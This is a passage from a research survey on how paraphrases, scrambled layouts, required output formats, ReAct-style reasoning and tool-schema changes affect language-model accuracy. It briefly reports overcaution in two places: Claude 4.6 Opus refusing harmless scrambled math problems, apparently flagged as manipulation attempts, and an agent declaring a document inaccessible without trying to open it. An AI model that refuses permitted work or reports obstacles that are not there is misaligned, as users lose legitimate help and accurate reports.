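Paraphrases still cause some errors in recent models. *Magenta* (2026) describes a test with reworded problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Accuracy fell from 90% to 86.7% for K2-Horizon-375B and from 80% to 70% for the much smaller K2-Horizon-7B. The competition has only 30 problems, so these drops amount to one and three problems. With Magenta, a system that checks the reasoning in Lean, both models solved every problem in either wording.

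The order of the facts can also matter. In *The Curse of Verbalization*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) rearranged mathematics problems to present the facts in the order the solution uses them, which consistently improved leading models' results. They suggest that models learn from human text to repeat information in the order they receive it, which hurts their results when the solution needs a different order.

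The largest losses come from unusual layouts. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered AIME problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. For example, they reversed the words, mixed two problems together letter by letter, or wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explained how to undo every alteration except one, which only added double negatives.

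| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's drop came mainly from refusals. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model.

The open-weight models did fairly well when words were substituted but badly when letters were rearranged. Qwen3 solved none of the problems whose letters were mixed with those of another problem. Rearranging letters breaks up the familiar tokens that a model normally reads, so the model has to reassemble the words one character at a time. The direction of the text also affected Gemini's results. It solved 99% of the AIME 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

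These tests measure decoding as well as reasoning, since a model that can't recover the text can't attempt the problem. The models also had to do both within 32,000 tokens, and running out counted as a failure. The low scores therefore don't show that the open models' mathematical reasoning depends on a standard layout.

Golikov and colleagues put several ordinary problems in one prompt, so that nothing needed decoding, and scored only the last. All five open-weight models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem than when they received it alone. In the models whose attention the researchers measured, the middle and late layers gave 10 to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while the models worked on the last one. That may have caused the errors, but the researchers did not test whether blocking this attention would restore accuracy.

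## What does a required output format cost?

Programs that use a language model's answer usually need it in a fixed form, such as JSON or XML. This requirement doesn't change the problem that the model reads, as a paraphrase or a new layout does, but it restricts what the model can write on the way to the answer. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define the cost as

format tax = performance with free-form output − performance with the required format

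Performance here means accuracy on reasoning tests and a quality score on writing tasks. In experiments since 2024, the effects of requiring an output format have ranged from a gain in performance to a loss of more than 60 percentage points. The effect depends largely on whether the format lets the model reason before it answers.

### Blocking invalid tokens

A developer can ask for a format in the prompt, but the model may still get it wrong. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the format. The developer supplies a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid, and the software changes the model's probabilities to

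p_constrained(x_t | x_<t) ∝ p(x_t | x_<t) × 1[x_t is valid]

Here x_t is the next token and x_<t is the text so far. The last factor is 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 if it doesn't. The symbol ∝ means the software rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

Suppose a model is about to solve a mathematics problem. It gives 84% of its probability to words such as "Let" and "First", 12% to an opening brace and 4% to a space. If the grammar allows only the brace and the space, their probabilities rise to 75% and 25%.

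This method checks whether a token is valid now, but not how likely the model is to finish with a valid answer. Suppose one first token has a probability of 90% but leads to a valid answer only 1% of the time, while another has a probability of 10% and always leads to one. Constrained decoding picks the first token 90% of the time. If the model wrote freely and the software kept only valid answers, just 8% of those answers would begin with that token. Researchers have developed methods to correct this distortion, assuming that it causes most of the format tax.

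### No room before the answer

A format can prevent useful reasoning simply by the order of its fields. Both of these replies are valid JSON:

- `{"reasoning": "47 × 6 = 282, 47 × 30 = 1410, 282 + 1410 = 1692", "answer": 1692}`
- `{"answer": 1692, "reasoning": "47 × 6 = 282, 47 × 30 = 1410, 282 + 1410 = 1692"}`

In the second reply, the model has to write 1692 before any of the partial products, so writing them out can't help it get the answer. The task becomes a no-CoT test, even though the reply contains an explanation. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem with JSON mode, a setting that makes a model reply in JSON. On one of the paper's tasks, Last Letter, which asks for the last letters of several words joined together, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every reply.

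A format may also have no field for reasoning. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models 100 problems from the hardest level of MATH. GPT-4o solved 56% when it wrote its steps freely, but 17% when the prompt asked for only a JSON object with the answer. Adding a reasoning field before the answer raised this to 59%. Three other models lost at most about five points with the answer-only format. They may have written steps anyway, since the format was only an instruction, or remembered some of these published problems.

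The largest drop in score in Fan's tests came from forced function calling, where the model must submit its answer through a tool call with named arguments. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the problems in free text but 10% with a forced call. It wrote only the arguments, so any reasoning had to fit into them, and its median reply shrank from 752 tokens to 328. When the call was optional, the model made it on only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%. GPT-4o often wrote an explanation and a function call in the same reply, and it scored about the same as in free text. The 10% score is therefore evidence only against forcing a call with no text before it.

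### A grammar with room for reasoning

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proved that an answer-only format limits what a transformer can compute. If a grammar allows only a finite set of outputs, such as "yes" and "no", the model can write no more than a fixed number of tokens, however long the input is. It therefore stays within TC0, like a single forward pass, and probably can't determine for every directed graph whether one node can be reached from another.

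The limit disappears if the grammar has the form

G_a → R G

where R generates the reasoning and G the answer in its original format. Building on Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, Banerjee and colleagues showed that a suitable transformer can then simulate a Turing machine in the R part and still finish with a valid answer. The impossibility result covers only finite sets of outputs. A JSON schema with a free-text field allows infinitely many, so the theorem doesn't predict any loss there.

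Their practical method, CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, such as <<. The software then applies the grammar until the closing marker, after which the model writes freely again. Banerjee and colleagues tested CRANE on a version of GSM-Symbolic whose answers are formulas with variables. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the nine models.

| Model | Grammar throughout | Free chain of thought | CRANE |
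|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| QwQ-32B | 38 | 43 | 46 |

The grammar itself did little harm. When models answered without reasoning, they scored between one point lower and five points higher with the grammar than without it. Most of their shortfall came from the missing written reasoning. CRANE also did better than an unconstrained chain of thought on every model, partly because fewer of its formulas had invalid syntax.

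Valid syntax mattered even more on FOLIO, where models translate statements into formal logic for a program to check. Llama-3.1-8B got 32% right with an unconstrained chain of thought and 39% under a grammar that allowed reasoning in comments. The grammar raised the share of translations that the program could read from 57% to 86%. With CRANE, the model got 46% right.

### The dispute over the first results

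Tam and colleagues started the public dispute about format requirements in 2024. They compared free text with JSON mode, instructions to use a format, and a two-step method in which the model answered in prose and then converted its answer. On reasoning tasks, stricter requirements generally lowered accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, solved 76% of GSM8K problems in free text, 75% when told to reply in JSON, and 49% when the prompt also prescribed the fields. Almost all its JSON was readable, so broken syntax can't explain the drop. On some classification tasks, however, JSON mode raised accuracy, perhaps because it narrowed the choice of answers.

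The main rebuttal came from .txt, a company that makes structured-output software. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt pointed out that the two conditions used different prompts. One JSON-mode prompt included the instruction that the model "must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, list any fields or mention JSON. Scoring was another problem, because a second language model had extracted the answers. On one set of recorded free-text replies, accuracy was 57% with this method, 35% with a strict search pattern and 61% with a more flexible one.

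Kurt then repeated the three reasoning tasks on Llama-3-8B with better prompts and the reasoning field first. Structured output scored slightly higher than unstructured output on all three: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on Shuffled Objects, in which the model tracks who holds what after a series of swaps.

The result did not carry over to every model. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, confirmed the result for Llama-3-8B and then tested GPT-4o-mini. On GSM8K and Last Letter, GPT-4o-mini scored about the same with free and structured output. On Shuffled Objects, it got 95% right in free text and 80 to 90% with three kinds of structured output. With three worked examples in the prompt, the gap grew to more than 20 points. Poor prompts had exaggerated the original losses, but some losses remained with better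 prompts.

### Ten models and four formats

In April 2026, Lee and colleagues made a broader comparison, asking six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The reasoning tests were MATH-500, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, and the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic. Every format had a place for reasoning before the answer, so a missing reasoning field could not have caused any loss.

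Correct answers counted even if the format was wrong. For MATH-500, Lee and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer matched the solution. Their first scoring program had missed correct answers written in unfamiliar markup, so it overstated the average loss in accuracy on that test as 10.1 points instead of 6.6.

The table shows each model's average free-form accuracy and the change in percentage points when a format was required. The models' separate thinking mode was off.

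| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format in the prompt only | With constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
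| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The study makes 144 comparisons on open models, covering six models, three tests and four formats, each with and without constrained decoding. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 of them and rose significantly in four. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results. Losses were most common on MATH-500, occurring in 40 of 48 comparisons. GPQA has only 198 questions, so it was less likely to reveal small losses.

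The three newer closed models lost almost nothing when the prompt alone set the format, and gained 1 to 13 points on most of the logic puzzles. In a sample of the puzzles that GPT-5.4-nano and Grok solved only with a format, most free-form failures were genuine reasoning errors. The template seems to have helped these models work through the clues in order. Because the companies don't publish their training methods, outsiders can't tell whether training on structured output made these models more robust.

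### Prompt or decoder

Lee and colleagues found that asking open models for a format lowered accuracy more than enforcing it with constrained decoding did. They gave the models the same prompt, which included the grammar and examples, with and without the constraint. The prompt alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the constraint lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, test and format with a significant effect, 36 already showed one without the constraint.

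Across all prompts, constrained decoding raised the share of valid replies from 56% to 92%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Better decoding methods could therefore recover only a small part of the accuracy these models lost relative to their free-form replies, which were 61.5% accurate.

GPT-5.4-nano is an exception. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 59 points when constrained decoding enforced XML, but by less than three when the prompt only asked for XML. Under the constraint, it often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5-nano scored 87% with the same prompt and constraint. GPT-5.4-nano had no such problem with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it mainly on that format.

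For the open models, part of the explanation may be that a required format changes how much they write. In 71% of about 110,000 pairs, the structured answer was shorter than the free-form answer to the same question. Answers went from right to wrong most often when the length changed most, whether they got shorter or longer. But the models sampled their tokens randomly, so some answers would have changed even if the format had not.

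### Reasoning first, formatting later

Lee and colleagues tried two ways to separate reasoning from formatting. In the first, the model answered freely, then converted its answer to the required format in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Accuracy sometimes rose above the free-form score, perhaps because the model could correct or complete its answer in the second call.

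The second way was to turn on the model's thinking mode, which produces a chain of thought before the visible reply. Scores rose in 43 comparisons and fell in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points. Extra reasoning would help on many of these problems in any format, so it is fairer to compare these results with free-form answers that also came after thinking. On each test, every open model scored at most about three points lower on average with the required format than with those free-form answers.

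Thinking did not help with writing in the same way. When Qwen3-32B had to write in LaTeX, its quality score fell by 6.8 points without thinking and 8.4 points with it. The loss remained when the judge saw the text without its markup, so the writing itself was worse. When the model wrote the text first and then converted it to LaTeX, its score fell by only half a point.

### A long schema and a matching prose prompt

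A prompt that asks for JSON is usually longer than one that asks only for an answer, and the extra instructions might do harm by themselves. In June 2026, Fan tested this with three prompts. One simply asked the model to think step by step. Another contained a 1,774-character JSON schema with fields for a restatement of the problem, its difficulty, the units, possible pitfalls, every calculation and an alternative method of checking. The third asked for the same information in ordinary prose. On the 100 hard MATH problems, the average accuracy over three runs was:

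| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The detailed instructions cost Haiku and GPT-4o-mini eight or nine points even in prose. JSON cost them another 28 and 19.

Haiku lost accuracy largely because its replies reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. With the long schema, 49 out of 100 replies reached it, and 45 of those were wrong. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, accuracy rose to 84.0%. The remaining gap of 4.7 points is small for a sample of 100 problems. Fan also classified 20 of 35 Haiku errors as missing reasoning and suggested that the model stops early to fill in the fields, but many of those replies may instead have reached the limit.

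A lack of space can't explain GPT-4o-mini's loss of accuracy, because none of its replies reached the limit and quadrupling the limit raised its accuracy only from 34% to 36%. Fan attributes the loss to competition for capacity, since the model has to keep track of brackets, quotation marks and fields while it solves the problem. The results for simpler schemas fit this explanation. GPT-4o-mini scored 58% with just a reasoning field and an answer field, about the same as in free text, and 47% with a list of steps. But the schemas differed in length, number of fields and nesting, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences lowered accuracy.

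Letting the models solve the problem before writing JSON raised Haiku's score from 54% to 82% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37% to 57%. The JSON in this test was also much simpler than the long schema, which may account for part of the gain. Haiku scored 90% with the two-field schema and no separate reasoning phase.

Fan concludes that a required format does little harm when a model has capacity to spare and more when the task is close to the model's limit. Across 16 combinations of model and test, models with higher accuracy on other hard tests did tend to lose less from JSON (rank correlation 0.50). The evidence for the strongest models is less convincing. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 AIME problems in free text and 91.0% with JSON. Ten problems went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.092). A model that solves 96% of the problems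 is also not close to its limit, and Fan's own rule of thumb is that formats are safe when accuracy is above 90%.

The claim that Sonnet loses nothing is also uncertain. When Fan later repeated the test with the long schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its other scores stayed the same. Fan suspects a change in Anthropic's service and kept the original figure.

### Two results for Claude Haiku 4.5

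Haiku lost 36 points in Fan's test but nothing in the one by Lee and colleagues, although both used JSON and problems from MATH. The set-ups differed in several ways:

| | Lee and colleagues | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500, of varying difficulty | 100, from the hardest level |
| JSON fields | reasoning and answer | long nested schema |
| Token limit | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Free-form accuracy | 91.8% | 88.7% |
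| JSON accuracy, format in the prompt only | 92.9% | 52.5% |

Difficulty explains little by itself, because Haiku's free-form scores were only three points apart. The schema and the token limit matter far more. On the hard problems, Haiku scored 90.3% with the short schema and the low limit, and 84.0% with the long schema and the high limit, so either shortening the schema or raising the limit removed most of the loss. The 36-point difference is too large for the small sample to explain, but 100 problems are too few to show whether the long schema still lowers Haiku's score by a few points when it has enough tokens.

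The two studies therefore agree that Haiku handles a short schema well and that a long one can use up its token limit. It is harder to explain why some models lose accuracy when they have enough tokens. Lee and colleagues found such losses in open models even with short schemas, whereas Fan found them in GPT-4o-mini only with more elaborate schemas. The extra instructions might cause some of the loss in the open models, since Lee and colleagues had no prose prompt of matching length.

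### No clear effect on GPT-4o

In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that format had no significant effect on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 cases. They tested JSON, XML and YAML on eight tasks, including GSM8K, Last Letter and judging whether code would compile. The prompts used a short schema that put the reasoning first. They combined the results for five versions of the instructions, in which the model played roles such as a detective or a chef.

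The 48 cases are 24 comparisons, each judged at two significance thresholds, 0.05 and 0.1. The five positive cases come from three comparisons, about as many as chance would produce at the looser threshold. Accuracy fell in two of the three, from 99.2% to 96.5% with JSON on Shuffled Objects and from 83.1% to 79.1% with YAML on the code task. It rose in the third, from 94.0% to 97.7% with YAML on Last Letter.

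A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that a format has no effect. On one task with only 40 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 25% to 33% with JSON, but the change wasn't significant. Other tasks were so easy that a small loss would be hard to detect. But on the two largest tasks, with 1,782 questions each, the formats changed average accuracy by no more than about two points. The findings fit Fan's result that GPT-4o lost nothing with a short schema. Yuan and colleagues also found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was consistently robust, while smaller models showed an effect of format or instructions in 7 of 24 cases.

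### Effects on extraction and variety

The output format can matter even when a task needs little reasoning. *Lost in Formatting* (2026) examines information extraction, in which a model pulls items such as names or dates out of a text. It reports that changing only the output format sometimes shifted the F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, by over 40%. No format was consistently best, so a developer would have to test several on their own model and data.

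A required format can also make answers less varied. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compares prose with structured formats on open requests such as "Name a tree". Even in prose, the models answered "oak" to that request 94% of the time. With a structured format, the average surprisal, which measures how unusual an answer is, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Taken individually, six of the 44 models changed significantly, all towards the most common answers. The models that gave the most distinctive answers in prose changed the most.

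## Does alternating thought and action help agents?

At every step, an agent must write its command in a format that the harness can parse and run. Many agents also write out their reasoning between commands. ReAct made this pattern popular in 2022, but critics have since questioned whether such agents succeed because of the reasoning.

### The ReAct loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets a language model choose between two kinds of output, actions and thoughts. An action goes to the environment, such as a game or a search tool, which returns an observation. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the text that the model reads before its next output. In the paper's notation, the agent chooses from A ∪ L, where A is the set of actions and L is the set of all texts. The model learns the pattern from a few worked examples in the prompt.

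One of their tests was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household. A short episode, in which the agent has to put a spray bottle on the toilet, might go like this:

| The model writes | The game returns |
|---|---|
| Thought: I need a spray bottle, then I can put it on the toilet. Cabinets are a likely place, so I'll start there. | OK |
| Action: go to cabinet 1 | a cloth, a bar of soap and a soap bottle |
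| Action: open cabinet 2 | a candle and a spray bottle |
| Thought: I have found the spray bottle, so I should take it next. | OK |
| Action: take the spray bottle | the agent now holds it |
| Action: go to the toilet | the toilet is empty |
| Action: put the spray bottle on the toilet | task complete |

The agent should use its thoughts to break the goal into steps, track which steps are done, and decide what to do next. It also uses them to recall general knowledge, such as where people keep spray bottles.

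With PaLM 540B, six ReAct prompts solved an average of 57% of the ALFWorld games, and the best of them solved 71%. The best prompt without thoughts solved 45%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent bought a fully suitable product 40% of the time with thoughts and 30% without. Compared with a chain of thought without actions, ReAct scored higher on a fact-checking test (60.9% against 56.3%) but lower on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts (27.4% against 29.4%).

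### Moving and changing the thoughts

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested which parts of the prompt mattered by changing the worked examples and running newer models on ALFWorld. A longer version of the study, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added prompts without thoughts. The table gives success rates from the later version, in percent.

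| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 34.3 | 44 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50 |
| At the start, without specific names | 41 | 50.7 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Thoughts with no relevant content | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
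| Sentences in each thought reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Failed actions added | 43.3 | 47 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Failed actions added and explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |

All three GPT models did better when the guidance came before the first action, so their success can't have come from alternating thoughts with actions. GPT-4 did best with no thoughts. The models also often failed to act on what they had written. After a thought, GPT-3.5 Instruct's next action was invalid 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's about 80% of the time.

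The evidence on whether the content of the thoughts matters is more mixed. Replacing the thoughts with empty advice, such as to take a deep breath, made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo but cut Claude's success rate from 56.6% to 30%. GPT-4 and Claude played only 60 games per prompt, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points, but Claude's drop is too large to dismiss as chance. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts has little influence, which fits the GPT models' results better than Claude's.

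The WebShop results are less useful because no model scored above 8% with any prompt. GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld with every prompt, partly because it wrote explanations before its commands and the game couldn't parse them, so its score reflects the interface more than its ability to plan.

### Similarity between the examples and the task

Standard ReAct prompts for ALFWorld contain two examples of the same type of task as the one to solve. Verma and colleagues also varied how similar the examples were to that task. The table again uses the later version's figures.

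| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50 |
| Different goal location, useless actions added | 30 | 42.5 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
| Shortest possible solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| One example of each of six task types | 32 | prompt too long | 23.3 | 50 |
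| One of the two from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20 | 60 |
| Both from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Every model failed almost completely when both examples came from another type of task, although the task types share up to 80% of their actions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score still fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when the thoughts were put at the start, so the dependence on similar examples is not specific to alternating thoughts with actions.

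Some of these failures might have occurred because the examples didn't show a command that the new task needed. But a missing command can't explain why GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when it was given examples of putting one object somewhere and then had to do the same with two, since both tasks use the same commands. For these models, having an example that closely matched the task mattered much more than where the thoughts appeared.

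### Models trained to use tools

All these models learned the loop from examples in the prompt, so the criticism may not apply to models trained to use tools. Yao and colleagues had already found that versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters did worse on HotpotQA with ReAct than with three other prompting methods, but that ReAct was the best of the four after the models were fine-tuned on 3,000 successful episodes.

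ALFWorld also makes it unusually easy to give all the guidance at the start, because the household doesn't change while the agent searches it. An agent that repairs software may have to change its plan after a test fails. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of models trained for such work, argues for alternating reasoning with tool calls on the grounds that reasoning done entirely in advance can't adapt to intermediate results.

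Reasoning before calls may also help a model keep using tools during reinforcement learning. *PRIOR* (2026) compares training examples with few, a medium number of, and many tool calls. The examples with many calls had much less reasoning before each one. In models trained on the medium and many-call sets, attempts that still used tools after reinforcement learning had longer reasoning before the early calls than attempts at the start of it. This is a correlation, so the longer reasoning may not have caused the continued tool use.

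### Discarding earlier reasoning between calls

Reasoning takes up space in the prompt, so some harnesses delete it after each turn and keep only the calls and results. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning improved the results of Qwen3 reasoning models by about 2 to 5% on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of tool calls. *DeepTool* (2026), which describes a model trained to alternate reasoning with tool calls, reports that keeping earlier reasoning helped on all seven benchmarks.

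An agent doesn't need to keep all of its written reasoning. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 260 long tasks in programming, office work, security and web use. After each step, a second model scored how predictable each block of reasoning was, and the software deleted the most predictable 80% but kept the tool calls and their results. The average reward rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718, while the agent read 25.5% fewer input tokens.

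Smaller experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest which reasoning an agent still needs. Keeping only the latest reasoning gave the same score as keeping all of it, but deleting the latest reasoning lowered it. Once the agent had written the relevant code to a file, deleting the reasoning made no difference. When a conclusion existed only in the reasoning, the agent later had to rework its reasoning or plan in 67.3% of cases, compared with 36.2% when the conclusion was also in a file, tool result or other outside record.

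### How much to reason before a call

Qi (2026), in *Brief Is Better*, varied how much the model reasoned before a single function call. Each of 200 BFCL tasks offered two to four functions, and the model had to choose one and fill in its arguments. The software stopped the reasoning at a fixed number of tokens and then asked for the call in JSON. This left some room to think, unlike a forced function call with no text before it. The table shows accuracy in percent.

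| Reasoning tokens allowed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0 | 40.5 | 29.5 |
| 32 | 64.0 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| 64 | 58.0 | 78.5 | 83.5 |
| 128 | 51.5 | 36.0 | 74.5 |
| 256 | 25.0 | 18.0 | 66.5 |
| 512 | 22.5 | 14.0 | 57.5 |

A few words of reasoning mainly helped the smallest model to choose the right function. With more, it started to choose wrongly again or to invent functions that weren't on the list. Its errors, as a percentage of all tasks, were:

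| Reasoning tokens allowed | Wrong function from the list | Invented function | Wrong arguments | Unreadable JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.5 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 28.0 | 18.0 | 27.5 | 1.5 |

Qi considers format erosion, in which long reasoning makes a model lose track of the required output format, but calls it secondary because unreadable JSON was rare. A prompt that made the model name a function first eliminated invented functions. Accuracy with this prompt was 64% for the smaller Qwen model and 83% for the larger one, as high as with 32 tokens of free reasoning.

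Constrained decoding, which allowed only function names from the list, recovered part of the accuracy lost at 256 tokens. It raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 25% to 58%, but the larger one's only from 18% to 33.5%. The larger model then chose the right functions but still got the arguments wrong.

The decline may be so steep partly because these models keep generating text after they have finished any useful reasoning. Both Qwen models always filled the whole allowance, even at 512 tokens. In one weather task, the smaller model reasoned for 256 tokens and then called an invented function about photosynthesis, which suggests that it had drifted from the task. Phi-3-mini stopped early in 68% of cases at 256 tokens, and its accuracy fell much less. Qi instead attributes the decline to worse reasoning. Qi also notes that reasoning models, which the study did not test, may benefit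 from a much larger allowance.

*DeepTool* reports that having enough tokens at each step was crucial for its model, so a 32-token limit would not suit every agent. The right amount of reasoning can also differ within a task. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that, in simulated physical environments, thinking mode improved planning by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 but lowered their success on precise actions such as alignment.

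### Internal signals that a tool is needed

Reasoning can also affect whether an agent calls a tool. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives examples in which an agent with thinking turned on tried to do a calculation itself and got it wrong, while the same agent without thinking used the code tool. In another case, the agent with thinking turned on decided that an online document was inaccessible without trying to open it.

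Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, studied this choice on tasks that ranged from simple sums to calculations with trillions, and from well-known facts to invented ones. They had six Qwen and Llama models answer without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for a task if the model failed. They then trained a simple classifier to predict whether a tool was necessary, using the model's internal vectors from before the model wrote anything.

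Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89 to 96% of the time, depending on the model. It also worked well within each difficulty level, so it wasn't just separating easy tasks from hard ones. This doesn't prove that the models use the information themselves. By default, they made more than one call per task on average, even though many tasks needed none.

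Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool often lowered their accuracy, from 79.5% to 31.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 83.1% to 47.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. These two models wrote that they would call a tool but failed to produce a valid call. Much of their loss therefore came from the switch between prose and the tool format.

When Qwen3-14B reasoned first and the prompt described tools as expensive, it skipped calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. Each skipped call lowered accuracy about five times as much on the hard tasks as on the easy ones.

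Sun and colleagues got better results by using the classifier directly. The software started the model's reply with a sentence saying either that it needed a tool or that it could solve the problem without one, depending on the classifier's prediction. Across the six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 points.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found an internal signal that affects whether a model calls a tool. They gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, pairs of programming requests that differed in one verb. For example, the model called a tool when asked to "write" a function but answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. They used the average difference between the internal vectors at layer 24 as a "tool-call vector". Adding this vector made the model call a tool for every request it had previously answered in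 text, and subtracting it stopped every call.

The same vector worked less reliably in long conversations with 16 to 43 tools, where subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls and adding it caused calls in 70% of turns that would otherwise have been text. Gong and colleagues also found that most of the tendency to call tools came from the part of the prompt that shows the format of a call. Without that part, Qwen3-8B hardly ever called a tool.

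Reasoning models may also settle on a tool call early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict the decision from a model's internal vectors before it began reasoning. Altering those vectors reversed 7 to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. But a decision can also form during the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model trained to decide whether to intervene. When the model reasoned first, its internal vectors from before the reasoning predicted the decision hardly better than the prompt's text did. With reasoning turned off, the model's internal vectors predicted the decision almost perfectly.

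### Changed tool descriptions and schemas

An agent may have to use tools whose descriptions or arguments differ from those it saw in training. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which small edits to descriptions greatly changed which tools models preferred. In one *AgentRobustBench* (2026) case, researchers only paraphrased the description of a tool that lists an organization's members. A small model trained to use tools then reasoned that the tool didn't fit the request and made no call.

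The size of a change to an agent's tools is a poor guide to how much it hurts performance. *AgentPerturb* (2026) reports the effects of 67 changes to the tools available to the model Hunyuan-3-High. Replacing a tool's description did the most harm, while adding a fake tool or removing a real one lowered the score by only about five points. The test had just 25 underlying tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain.

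Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*. They rewrote tool schemas, which list the available functions and their arguments, without changing what the agent could do. For example, an agent might change an order through a dedicated function, an option in a general function, or separate calls that open, fill in and confirm the change. Software translated every version into the same underlying action, and the 2,748 tasks stayed the same.

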